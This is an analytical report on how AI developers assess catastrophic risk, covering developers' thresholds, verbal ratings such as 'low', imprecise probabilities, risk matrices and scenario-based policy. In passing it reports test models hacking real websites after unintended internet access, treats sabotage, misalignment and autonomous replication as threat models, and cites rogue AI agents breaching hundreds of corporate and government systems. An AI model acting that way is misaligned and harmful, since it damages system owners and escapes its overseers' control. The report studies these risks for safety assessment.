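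A similar judgement affects which hazards are included. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic gives sabotage priority partly because the harm would be "at least plausible" if models were about as capable as its human research scientists. This is a verbal estimate of P(H | C), so the company has judged what would happen if such models arrived without forecasting when they will. Cyber attacks are not among the core hazards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company needs to include them in practice.

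OpenAI states its criteria more openly in its *Preparedness Framework*, which it revised in April 2025. To become a "tracked category", a hazard must meet five conditions:

- There is a plausible path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the danger.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
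- People could not already cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, without frontier AI.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The first condition is a weak judgement of likelihood, because a plausible path may still be very improbable. The fourth resembles the comparison between P(H | C) and P(H | not-C). The condition about tests doesn't concern likelihood, so a probable hazard could fail to qualify because nobody knows how to measure it. That makes sense for a system that relies on tests, but it makes a missing threshold poor evidence that a hazard is unlikely.

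OpenAI's tracked categories in that version are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Hazards that do not meet all five conditions can become "research categories", which include nuclear and radiological weapons and autonomous replication. For these, OpenAI works on threat descriptions and better tests but has not set a capability level that automatically requires safeguards.

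Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum ability a model would need to follow one of them. Likelihood enters partly through the word "foreseeable" and partly through the level for weapons of mass destruction, which refers to help that produces additional *expected* harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, so applying this level requires estimates of both, which the definition does not provide. Google DeepMind describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

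All three companies once gave autonomous replication a more prominent place than it has in these versions. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, made it a threshold for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company reduced it to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had a capability level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves, but the September 2025 version has no separate level for this. OpenAI's 2023 draft included replication in a tracked category called model autonomy, and the 2025 revision moved it to the research list.

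Anthropic explains that it used replication as a trigger while it learned more about the threats, and later concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not require the stronger safeguards. Its recent risk reports still cover replication as one of several ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. A developer can therefore keep studying a hazard that it considers too speculative or too mild to have its own threshold, but it gives up the automatic response that was the main attraction of an if-then commitment.

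### "Very low" and "low"

A threshold determines when a developer must act, but not how much risk remains afterwards. Anthropic's policy now requires the company to assess the remaining risk every three to six months, which it does in words. The table compares the ratings in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, with those in the Mythos 5.1 system card from September.

| Hazard | February 2026 | September 2026 |
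|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Threshold not crossed |

The summary of findings in the February report gives no probabilities for "low" and "very low", so readers cannot tell how much the two differ. Anthropic does give a number for the size of the harm. It prioritises forms of sabotage that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%. But it does not say how likely such sabotage is.

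The rating for misalignment risk changed in small steps. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, calls the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which indicates an increase within the category but not its size. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 first listed the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body, and Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25. In August, the company deliberately raised the rating to "low". A numerical scale would have let readers judge whether that change was larger than the one in April.

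According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic supports its August rating by dividing the main misalignment risk into several types. For each type, Anthropic in effect multiplies the probability that the risk occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts this formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. The inputs are also phrases, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and there is no rule for multiplying phrases, so two careful readers could accept every input and reach different ratings.

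Anthropic concluded that its specific claims supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. This is reasonable if the rating is a credence. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of an argument that puts a risk at 0.01%, and thinks the risk would be 2% if the argument were wrong. The overall credence is then about 0.2%, almost all of it from the chance that the argument is wrong. Mowshowitz, who disputes several of the claims, agreed that such doubts justified at least "low". Mowshowitz distrusts the company's monitoring partly because it had overlooked unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, including three incidents in which models hacked real websites.

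But Anthropic has used "low" in two ways. In February, it rated novel weapons "low" and mentioned substantial uncertainty separately. In August, it included its uncertainty about misalignment in the rating itself. A reader comparing the two can't tell whether "low" is a best guess or a best guess with a margin for error. The evidence behind a rating can also be weaker than the wording suggests. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated R&D.

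### When thresholds move

An if-then commitment is worth little if the developer can rewrite the "if" when a model is about to meet it. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. Mowshowitz would allow some loosening, since developers would never agree to strict rules they could never relax, but wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event.

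Anthropic has often revised its thresholds, for reasons of varying strength. In October 2024 it stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too quickly for the board to approve each one. It also dropped a six-fold buffer between current models and a threshold, because the science could not support a precise figure. These are fair criticisms of the old rules, but the new ones leave more to the judgement of the company that wants to release the model.

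The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define. Under the July 2026 version, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress matched the gain from 9 times as much computing power, a year at double speed would match the gain from 81 times as much.

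In its July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research while other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. It excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. The reasoning is coherent, but it means the threshold might not be crossed even when models are already doing a large share of the research. The models were also improving at the time of the revision. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 62.8% on a test of its ability to substitute for the company's researchers, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. That doesn't show that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it, but outsiders have the most reason to ask about that when a threshold is revised while models are improving.

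In May 2026 Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for novel weapons to match more closely the threat it was worried about. The new threshold depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. Mowshowitz considers that a reasonable main scenario but worries that it ignores other routes to the same harm. Some revisions have instead broadened what the thresholds cover. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources.

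The largest change was to what Anthropic commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. Earlier versions of the policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 the company replaced this with plans it expects to carry out regardless of what others do, and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep, but warns that other companies may use the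 change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic still promises to hold back a model that crosses the automated research threshold if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable one. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. To know whether this promise applies, the company must forecast when other developers will reach that capability.

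Developers could make threshold revisions easier to judge by reporting whether their models would have crossed both the old and new thresholds for some time after each change. Anthropic already publishes a list of changes with each version of its policy, but outsiders cannot tell from that list alone whether a particular model would have been judged differently under the previous version.

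## Giving a range in place of one category

Readers can't always tell from a single percentage, or from the word "low", how sure the assessor is. An assessor might write "3%" after a thousand trials or on a hunch. A range such as "between 0.7% and 22%" at least shows how far the evidence narrows the answer. Philosophers and statisticians call this approach imprecise probability, which uses a set or interval of probabilities when the evidence does not single out one number.

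### Why one number can claim too much

In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder explains the motive for giving a range with three urns of a hundred marbles each. The first holds fifty black marbles and fifty white. The second holds only black and white marbles, in an unknown proportion. The colours in the third are unknown. You should be 50% confident of drawing a black marble from the first urn. Many people would say 50% for the second too, because they have no reason to favour either colour. For the third, the same reasoning gives 50% if the options are "black" and "not black", but one in eleven if the options are the eleven basic colour words of English.

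Forecasts of AI capabilities can have the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability will arrive within the next two years, and that developers quadruple the computing power they use each year. Two assessors both claim to have no reason to favour one outcome over another. One spreads credence evenly over time and gives the first year 50%. The other spreads it evenly over computing power, which grows from 1 unit to 4 in the first year and from 4 to 16 in the second, and so gives the first year only 20%.

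The philosopher James Joyce concludes that it is a mistake to demand a single number. He distinguishes the balance of evidence (the direction it points in) from its weight (how much of it there is). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), his approach would give a 50% chance of heads to a coin that has landed heads in half of a hundred tosses, and a range from 0 to 100% to a coin that nobody has ever tossed, even though 50% seems right for both. The statistician Peter Walley, who wrote the first systematic book on imprecise probabilities in 1991, argued similarly that even the cleverest reasoning cannot find a most probable hypothesis when there is little information.

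Defenders of single numbers reply that the weight of evidence behind a credence is reflected in how much new evidence would change it. A single head barely changes an opinion based on a hundred coin tosses but greatly changes one based on none. This reply works well for someone who can inspect all of the assessor's opinions. It helps much less with a risk matrix, because a reader who sees "unlikely" in a cell can't tell how easily the assessor would change that rating.

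### Sets of credences and probability boxes

The usual formal model is a set of credence functions, or credal set. You can think of it as a committee whose members each have a precise credence in every event and opinions that fit the evidence. The lower probability of an event is the smallest credence any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. If the committee's credences in a disaster run from 0.7% to 22%, its credences in no disaster run from 78% to 99.3%. When new evidence comes in, every member updates in the ordinary way.

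These bounds can be read as betting prices. An assessor with a single credence has one fair price for a ticket that pays one pound if the disaster happens. An assessor with the range above would buy the ticket for less than 0.7 pence, sell it for more than 22 pence, and could refuse to trade at any price in between. Philosophers disagree about how to choose between actions using such a range, and Elga argues in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that no rule for this is satisfactory.

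Ranges can also come from precise estimates. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a capability emerges at 60%, and another puts the chance that some group seriously attempts an attack at 50%. Nobody knows how the two are related. Multiplying them gives 30%, but only if they are independent. If they exclude each other as far as the numbers allow, the chance of both is 10%, and if every world with an attempt is also one with the capability, it is 50%. In general, for events *X* and *Y*:

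max(0, P(X) + P(Y) − 1) ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ min(P(X), P(Y))

An assessor who doesn't know how the events are linked can report "10% to 50%" without inventing a figure for the link.

Engineers use a probability box for a quantity such as an arrival date. Its two curves give the lowest and highest probability that the quantity falls at or below each value. Suppose a capability that has not yet arrived has between a 5% and a 60% chance of arriving at the start of each year. The chance that it has arrived by the start of the third year is then between 14% and 94%. The box allows every pattern of arrival that stays between the two curves, which may be more than the assessor intended. For example, it allows a 5% chance of arrival in the first year followed by an 83% chance in the second, even though the assumed maximum for any year was 60%.

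### The running example with ranges

The three-year risk of 2.8% in the running example came from a 25% yearly chance of arrival and a 2% yearly chance of harm afterwards. Suppose the assessor can only narrow the chance of arrival to between 5% and 60% and the chance of harm after arrival to between 0.5% and 10%. The yearly chance of harm without the capability stays at 0.2%. The table gives the three-year risk for the ends of both ranges and for the original figures.

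| Yearly chance of arrival | Harm 0.5% a year | Harm 2% a year | Harm 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| 25% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 12.1% |
| 60% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 21.9% |

The risk rises with both inputs, so its lowest and highest values are in opposite corners of the table. It ranges from about 0.7% to 22%, which spans three bands of a matrix divided at 1% and 10%. On the matrix at the start of this report, the same catastrophic hazard could rank as medium, high or extreme.

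This result is hard to record in one cell, but it shows which evidence would help most. The risk ranges from 1.1% to 4.8% when harm is fixed at 2% and only arrival varies, and from 1.0% to 12.1% when arrival is fixed at 25% and only harm varies. Better evidence about what people would do with the capability would therefore narrow the range more than a better forecast of its arrival. If that evidence showed that the yearly chance of harm was between 1% and 4%, the three-year risk would be between 0.8% and 9.3%, even with no progress on forecasting.

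An assessor who wants a single number could average the table. Weighting all nine cells equally gives 5.4%. Giving the middle cell half the weight and splitting the rest equally produces 4.3%, and averaging only the four corners produces 6.8%. All three are well above the middle cell's 2.8%, because the worst corner raises the average more than the best corner lowers it. Putting the middle value of each input into the formula may therefore understate the risk, even for an assessor who wants a single number. But the evidence gives no basis for choosing one set of weights over another.

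### How a risk matrix can misrank hazards

An assessor who knows every probability exactly can still rank hazards wrongly with a risk matrix. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. It can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Cox also showed that if severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common, a matrix can lead to decisions that are worse than random.

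Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) explain in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* how this can happen with a matrix of only four cells, where frequency and severity are each low or high. A hazard is rated low risk if both are low, and medium risk if only one is high.

Suppose the frequency and severity scales both run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5, and every hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is rated medium because its severity is high, but its actual risk, frequency times severity, is 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low, although its risk is 0.14. Under these assumptions, every medium hazard has a smaller risk than every low one, so a manager who dealt with the medium hazards first would always choose the smaller risk and would do better choosing at random.

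It is less clear how often matrices misrank hazards in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested the idea on twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated, as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix still ranked the infections correctly. It misranked hazards only when the researchers added four invented ones that roughly fitted the pattern of the real ones. Even with the real data, however, the matrix lost detail, since the largest risk in the "low" category was a thousand times the smallest. The researchers recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

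The negative correlation between severity and likelihood probably exists for AI hazards too. Vatanpour and colleagues expect it wherever people have already worked to make serious accidents rare, and a catastrophe usually requires more things to go wrong than a minor harm does.

Ranges can replace some of the matrix's rankings with ones that better reflect the evidence, though they do not fix the matrix itself. Suppose three hazards would do equal damage, and their probabilities are 0.7% to 22%, 2% to 4%, and 0.01% to 0.1%. The third is clearly the smallest risk. The evidence does not show which of the other two is larger, and an assessor can say so. A matrix filled in from middle values could put those two in the same cell, which would hide how much less certain the first estimate is.

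### After ten generations without the capability

The ranges so far were given without a calculation, but statisticians can calculate one even from a record in which the event has never happened. Suppose developers have released ten generations of leading models, none with a certain capability, and we want to estimate how likely the next generation is to have it. The observed frequency is zero, but few people would conclude that the capability is impossible.

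The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If an event has occurred *k* times in *n* trials, the rule gives it a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next trial. For zero occurrences in ten trials, that is 1/12, or about 8%. The rule assumes that every possible underlying frequency was equally likely before the first trial, the same kind of assumption that caused trouble with the urns.

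Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, describes a more general formula with two settings. One is the starting credence, *g*. The other, *s*, measures stubbornness, and works like a number of imaginary earlier trials that the assessor counts alongside the real ones. After *k* occurrences in *n* trials, the credence is:

(*gs* + *k*)/(*s* + *n*)

A starting credence of one half and an *s* of 2 give Laplace's rule. Walley's imprecise beta model keeps *s* fixed but uses every starting credence between 0 and 1. The lower probability is then *k*/(*n* + *s*) and the upper is (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*). With ten generations, no occurrences and *s* = 2, the probability for the next generation ranges from 0 to 1/6, or about 17%.

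The lower end stays at zero until the capability first appears, while the upper end falls with each generation that lacks it. If the eleventh generation had the capability, the range for the twelfth would be 1/13 to 3/13. After ten generations without the capability, the chance that at least one of the next three has it is 21% by Laplace's rule and between 0 and 40% by Walley's model.

These figures depend on the choice of *s*. The upper limit for the next generation is 1/11 with *s* = 1 and 1/3 with *s* = 5. Bradley thinks the choice should reflect how willing a person is to risk jumping to conclusions. That is reasonable for belief in general, but developers should probably tell regulators which *s* they used, because a low value makes a clean record look more reassuring.

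A more serious problem is that both methods treat the generations as interchangeable, like repeated tosses of one coin. Successive AI models are usually more capable than their predecessors, so the latest failure is better evidence about the next model than the first failure is. Suppose scores on a set of preparatory tasks rose from 5% to 80% over the ten generations. Anyone who saw those scores would expect the eleventh generation to be more likely to succeed than the first was, but the formula counts only the ten failures. The upper limit of 1/6 would be reasonable if the process were not changing, but an assessor who thinks ability is rising needs a higher limit.

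### Bands, levels and scales

Some existing methods already report uncertainty in forms other than a single number. Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) developed a framework that adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace how accidents could develop and estimate how likely they are. For hazards without a history, they ask for bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. They compare this to probability bounds analysis, the family of methods that includes probability boxes.

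An assessor starts from a list of an AI system's features, grouped into its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor takes one feature at a time, imagines it at the highest level plausible for that system, holds the others fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessment therefore includes hazards that no test has yet demonstrated. For each hazard, the assessor traces a path from the feature to the harm and uses reference examples to choose bands for likelihood and severity. The assessor also records the assumptions and uncertainties at each step so that others can see where they build up. A software workbook combines the results into a report card.

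The designers preferred rough answers about the whole field to exact ones about a few familiar dangers. They acknowledge on their website, PRA for AI, that assessors may still judge the same hazard differently, that the ready-made categories may limit assessors' imagination, and that the method may miss dangers nobody has foreseen.

A band that covers a factor of ten can also be narrower than the range the evidence supports. An assessor who selects "1% to 10%" claims to know the risk to within a factor of ten, but in the running example the defensible range covers a factor of about thirty. The assessor would have to mark several bands, or choose one and rely on the written record to show how uncertain the choice was.

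To help analysts decide how much detail to give, the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell described six levels of treating uncertainty in a 1996 paper, *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis*. At level 0 the analyst only establishes that a hazard exists. At level 1 the analyst assumes the worst case, and at level 2 uses a plausible upper bound. Level 3 gives a best estimate, level 4 a full probability distribution over the possible losses, and level 5 several such distributions, to show how much experts or models differ.

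The methods in this report fit roughly on that scale. OpenAI's requirement of a "plausible path" to severe harm is close to level 0, and the medical-software rule that assumes a fault will occur is close to level 1. In the running example, 22% is a level 2 answer and 2.8% is a level 3 answer. The full table partly meets level 5. A higher level takes more work and isn't always needed. If a safeguard is cheap and the worst case is terrible, level 1 may be enough to justify it.

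The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, addresses the problem with two scales. Its 2010 guidance defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, "unlikely" as at most 33%, and "exceptionally unlikely" as at most 1%. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Findings with a likelihood word carry high confidence unless the panel says otherwise. Where scientists know less, they can give only an order of magnitude or the direction of a change.

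Separating the scales would remove the ambiguity in Anthropic's two uses of "low", only one of which included a margin for uncertainty. It also gives information that the width of a range cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one who says a coin favours heads and one who says it favours tails. The range may be wide even though there is plenty of evidence, because the evidence conflicts. A regulator would respond differently to conflicting evidence than to a lack of evidence, perhaps by asking why the witnesses disagree instead of ordering more tests. The panel's likelihood scale would still need finer divisions for catastrophic hazards, since it puts 0.9% and 0.0001% in the same category.

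### When evidence widens a range

With imprecise probabilities, evidence sometimes widens a range instead of narrowing it, which is called dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrates this with a puzzle. Someone takes a statement you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They paint over the heads and tails markings so that you can't tell which side is heads, then toss the coin, and it lands with the statement facing up.

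Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now the coin shows heads only if the statement is true, and your credence in the statement runs from 0 to 100%, so your credence in heads must too. The range would have widened in the same way if the denial had landed facing up, so you could have predicted before the toss that you would end up with no opinion on whether a fair coin had landed heads.

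White argues that this violates the Reflection Principle, under which your credence now should match the credence you expect to have after learning more. If you know your credence will be 0 to 100% whatever you see, it should already be 0 to 100%, which is absurd for a fair coin. He takes this as a reason to keep credences precise. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, agrees that the puzzle makes Joyce's account untenable unless its defenders can give a compelling reason to reject the principle. Carr (2019) offers a way to keep credences precise while accepting that evidence is often vague. She treats the vagueness as uncertainty about which precise credence the evidence supports.

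Joyce and others reply that the two outcomes lead to different states of belief, even though the range for heads is the same in both. Committee members who believe the statement become confident of heads if it faces up and of tails if its denial does. Each member satisfies the Reflection Principle, and only the summary range seems to violate it. People with different precise opinions about the statement would also disagree more about the coin after the toss, without any of them having reasoned badly.

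A version of the example with an AI test shows why this matters to assessors. Suppose an assessor has good reason to put the chance that a model has a dangerous capability at 10%. A new test either flags the model or clears it, but nobody knows how reliable the test is. The chance that it flags a model with the capability could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, and so could the chance that it flags a model without it. Whether the test flags the model or clears it, the assessor's estimate widens from exactly 10% to a range of 1.2% to 50%.

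The assessor has learned nothing useful here, because the assumptions allow for a test that flags incapable models more often than capable ones. Ruling out such a test is enough to make the result informative. A clear result then gives a range of 1.2% to 10%, and a flag gives 10% to 50%. Dilation here shows that the assessor needs to know more about the test before using it. It also shows that a range can widen without the assessor having less evidence than before.

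### When evidence cannot narrow a range

The opposite problem is belief inertia, in which a range never narrows however much evidence arrives. If an assessor knows nothing about whether a capability exists, they might adopt the full range from 0 to 100%. A test then gives a result that is nine times as likely if the capability exists as if it doesn't. A committee member who began at 50% moves to 90%, and one who began at 1% moves to 8%. But because the committee has members at every starting point, some member still ends up at every final credence. The range is still 0 to 100%, and another hundred such results would not change it.

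Walley accepted this. In his view, the full range represents complete ignorance, and someone who has ruled out nothing should not expect to learn. Someone who starts with even a slightly narrower range can learn much more. If the committee starts with a range of 1% to 99%, one such result raises the lower limit to 8%, two independent results raise it to 45%, and three raise it to 88%.

Removing extreme starting credences is not always enough, however, because it leaves stubborn committee members in place, as Vallinder points out. In the case of the ten model generations, a member could start at 99% and barely move after ten failures, or even ten thousand. Bradley's solution is to limit stubbornness instead, as fixing *s* at 2 does. The imprecise beta model then starts with almost the full range and narrows to 0 to 1/6 after ten generations.

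Vallinder's deeper objection is that any such limit comes from the assessor, not the evidence. Ranges were meant to avoid claiming more than the evidence supports, and he argues that an assessor who took this seriously would have to include the stubborn members too. Belief inertia would then affect almost every belief. If the assessor may exclude the stubborn members by judgement, ranges lose much of their advantage over single numbers, which also rest on judgement. Bradley replies that a limit on stubbornness is not arbitrary, because it reflects the assessor's attitude to the risk of being wrong.

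Vallinder's objection is a reason for risk assessors not to treat the ends of a range as if the evidence alone had fixed them. The 5% and 60% in the running example are judgements, just as 25% was. They are easier to defend, because a critic has to argue that the truth lies outside the range, not just that another number inside it is as good. But an assessor can make almost any range defensible by widening it, and a developer that wanted to avoid a high rating could emphasise the lower end. A range is much more useful if the assessor explains why the chance of arrival could not be 2% or 80%, and which observation would move each limit.

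## Declining to give numbers and working with scenarios

If an assessor cannot explain why the yearly chance of a capability's arrival should lie between 5% and 60%, both ends of the range are guesses. The assessor can instead give no figure and look for precautions that make sense without one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a prominent case for taking this approach to the gravest AI hazards in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, because nobody can justify those estimates to a sceptic.

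### Past cases, theory and judgement

A forecaster can justify a probability with a reference class of past cases, a theory, or personal judgement. In car insurance, choosing a different reference class might change an estimate by 20%, which still leaves it accurate enough to set a price. For human extinction through AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to the main uncertainties, which are whether developers will build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

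A theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has observed the largest asteroid impacts, but scientists can estimate how often they occur by extrapolating from thousands of observed small ones, using the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. AI researchers have no comparable rule for extrapolating from small incidents to large ones.

Estimates then have to rest on judgement, and judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect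 that the numbers mostly reflect the views participants already held.

The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in 1921, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight called this risk, and reserved "uncertainty" for cases where people have no sound way to assign probabilities. On this view, an assessor who writes "3%" beside human extinction is presenting uncertainty as risk.

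### Track records and rare events

Forecasters can also cite their past accuracy as a reason to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to AI catastrophes, and they use two imaginary forecasters to show that track records are a weak test of small probabilities. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% confident that the first would do better on the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy.

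The figure is so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, and only 1% of those events are rare enough for the flaw to matter. If both predicted the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand events would be enough. Nobody has even a thousand resolved forecasts of AI catastrophes, so the argument still holds for such forecasts.

The objection is weaker for capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasting milestones such as benchmark scores, where results arrive often enough to show who forecasts well. In the two-term formula, their objection therefore applies mostly to P(H | C), the chance of harm once the capability exists, and much less to P(C). They also direct it at extinction and at public policy, and accept that forecasts may help companies with their own decisions. A chemical attack that kills fifty people is much closer to past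 experience than extinction is, so there is more evidence on which to base an estimate.

They single out public policy because they hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, anyone who wants to restrict AI development has to justify the probability estimate behind the restriction. For the same reason, they discuss at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk and leave aside why forecasters might underestimate it.

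### Policies that work in several futures

In the early 2000s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed a method called robust decision making for problems where nobody can agree on the probabilities. Analysts simulate a proposed policy in many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again. They want a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

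In this example, which uses invented costs, a government can wait, prepare by improving disease surveillance and hospitals, or restrict access to AI models. Preparing costs 5 units and halves the damage from any epidemic. Restricting access costs 40 units and prevents 95% of the damage from an AI-assisted biological attack, but does nothing about natural epidemics. The table gives the total cost of each policy in three futures. A policy's regret is its total cost minus the lowest total cost in the same future.

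| Policy | No epidemic | Natural epidemic | AI-assisted attack | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 200 | 150 |
| Prepare | 5 | 35 | 105 | 55 |
| Restrict | 40 | 100 | 50 | 65 |

Preparing has the smallest worst-case regret. It is never a disastrous choice, and the government can see this without estimating how likely an attack is.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar preference in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They want policies to be robust, meaning helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their main recommendation is resilience, which means taking steps now to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They sort the measures into four groups and expect three to help whatever AI becomes. Measures in these three groups include protecting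 the free press, building technical expertise in government, and setting up early warning systems. The fourth group includes open releases of AI models, which they think would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would still pursue this group cautiously, although it isn't robust by their own definition.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, because a single leak or a cheaper way to train models could defeat it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that restrictions delay access by at most a few months, since openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. Better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Similarly,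 stronger computer security could help against autonomous replication, because it would hinder human intruders as well as a model trying to copy itself. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government has done little of this work, which requires many agencies to cooperate.

### Whether a choice of safeguards implies a probability

Defenders of forecasting reply that a government can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. If it prepares instead of restricting, it is acting as though an attack were fairly unlikely. The example makes it possible to work out how unlikely. Suppose a natural epidemic has a 20% chance of occurring in the period, a kind of figure for which history provides some evidence, and let *p* be the chance of an AI-assisted attack. The average costs are then:

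- Wait: 12 + 200*p*
- Prepare: 11 + 100*p*
- Restrict: 52 + 10*p*

Preparing is cheaper than waiting even if *p* is zero, because it saves more in natural epidemics than it costs. It is cheaper than restricting as long as *p* is below about 46%. The government's choice to prepare therefore implies only that *p* is below about 46%. Two assessors who put *p* at 0.1% and 10% would choose the same policy, so they would not need to settle their disagreement.

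Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can in principle assign probabilities to unique events, and object only that the existing estimates for AI catastrophe lack evidence. They want governments to choose policies compatible with many estimates, and to reject those that make sense only if the risk is high.

The answer works less well when the possible damage is much larger. If an attack would cost 2,000 units instead of 200, preparing leaves a cost of 1,005 and restricting leaves 140. Restricting then has the smallest maximum regret, and the lowest average cost once *p* exceeds about 4.6%. Informed people disagree about whether a risk is above or below 5%, so here the government needs some view of the probability. A reader who commented on the 2024 essay made the related point that when nobody knows the risk, policies should also do more good than harm if it turns out to be high.

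Analysts also judge likelihood when they decide which futures to include. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for building government capacity to suit a broad range of AI scenarios, states as its first assumption that there is a "real possibility" of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years. Someone who rejected that assumption would see less reason to pay for the capacity.

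*AI as Normal Technology* gives less weight to catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing the wrong goals, because Narayanan and Kapoor consider the risk speculative. They call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. Early 2025 estimates, for example, gave one asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, but later measurements showed that the true risk was zero. One of their reasons for considering misalignment speculative is that an AI system that misread its instructions would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. Pazzanese (2026) reports in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that rogue agents from four leading AI companies breached hundreds of corporate and government computer systems during 2026. Although none of these breaches was a catastrophe, they weaken Narayanan and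 Kapoor's argument because they show that companies give AI systems consequential access before the systems are reliable.

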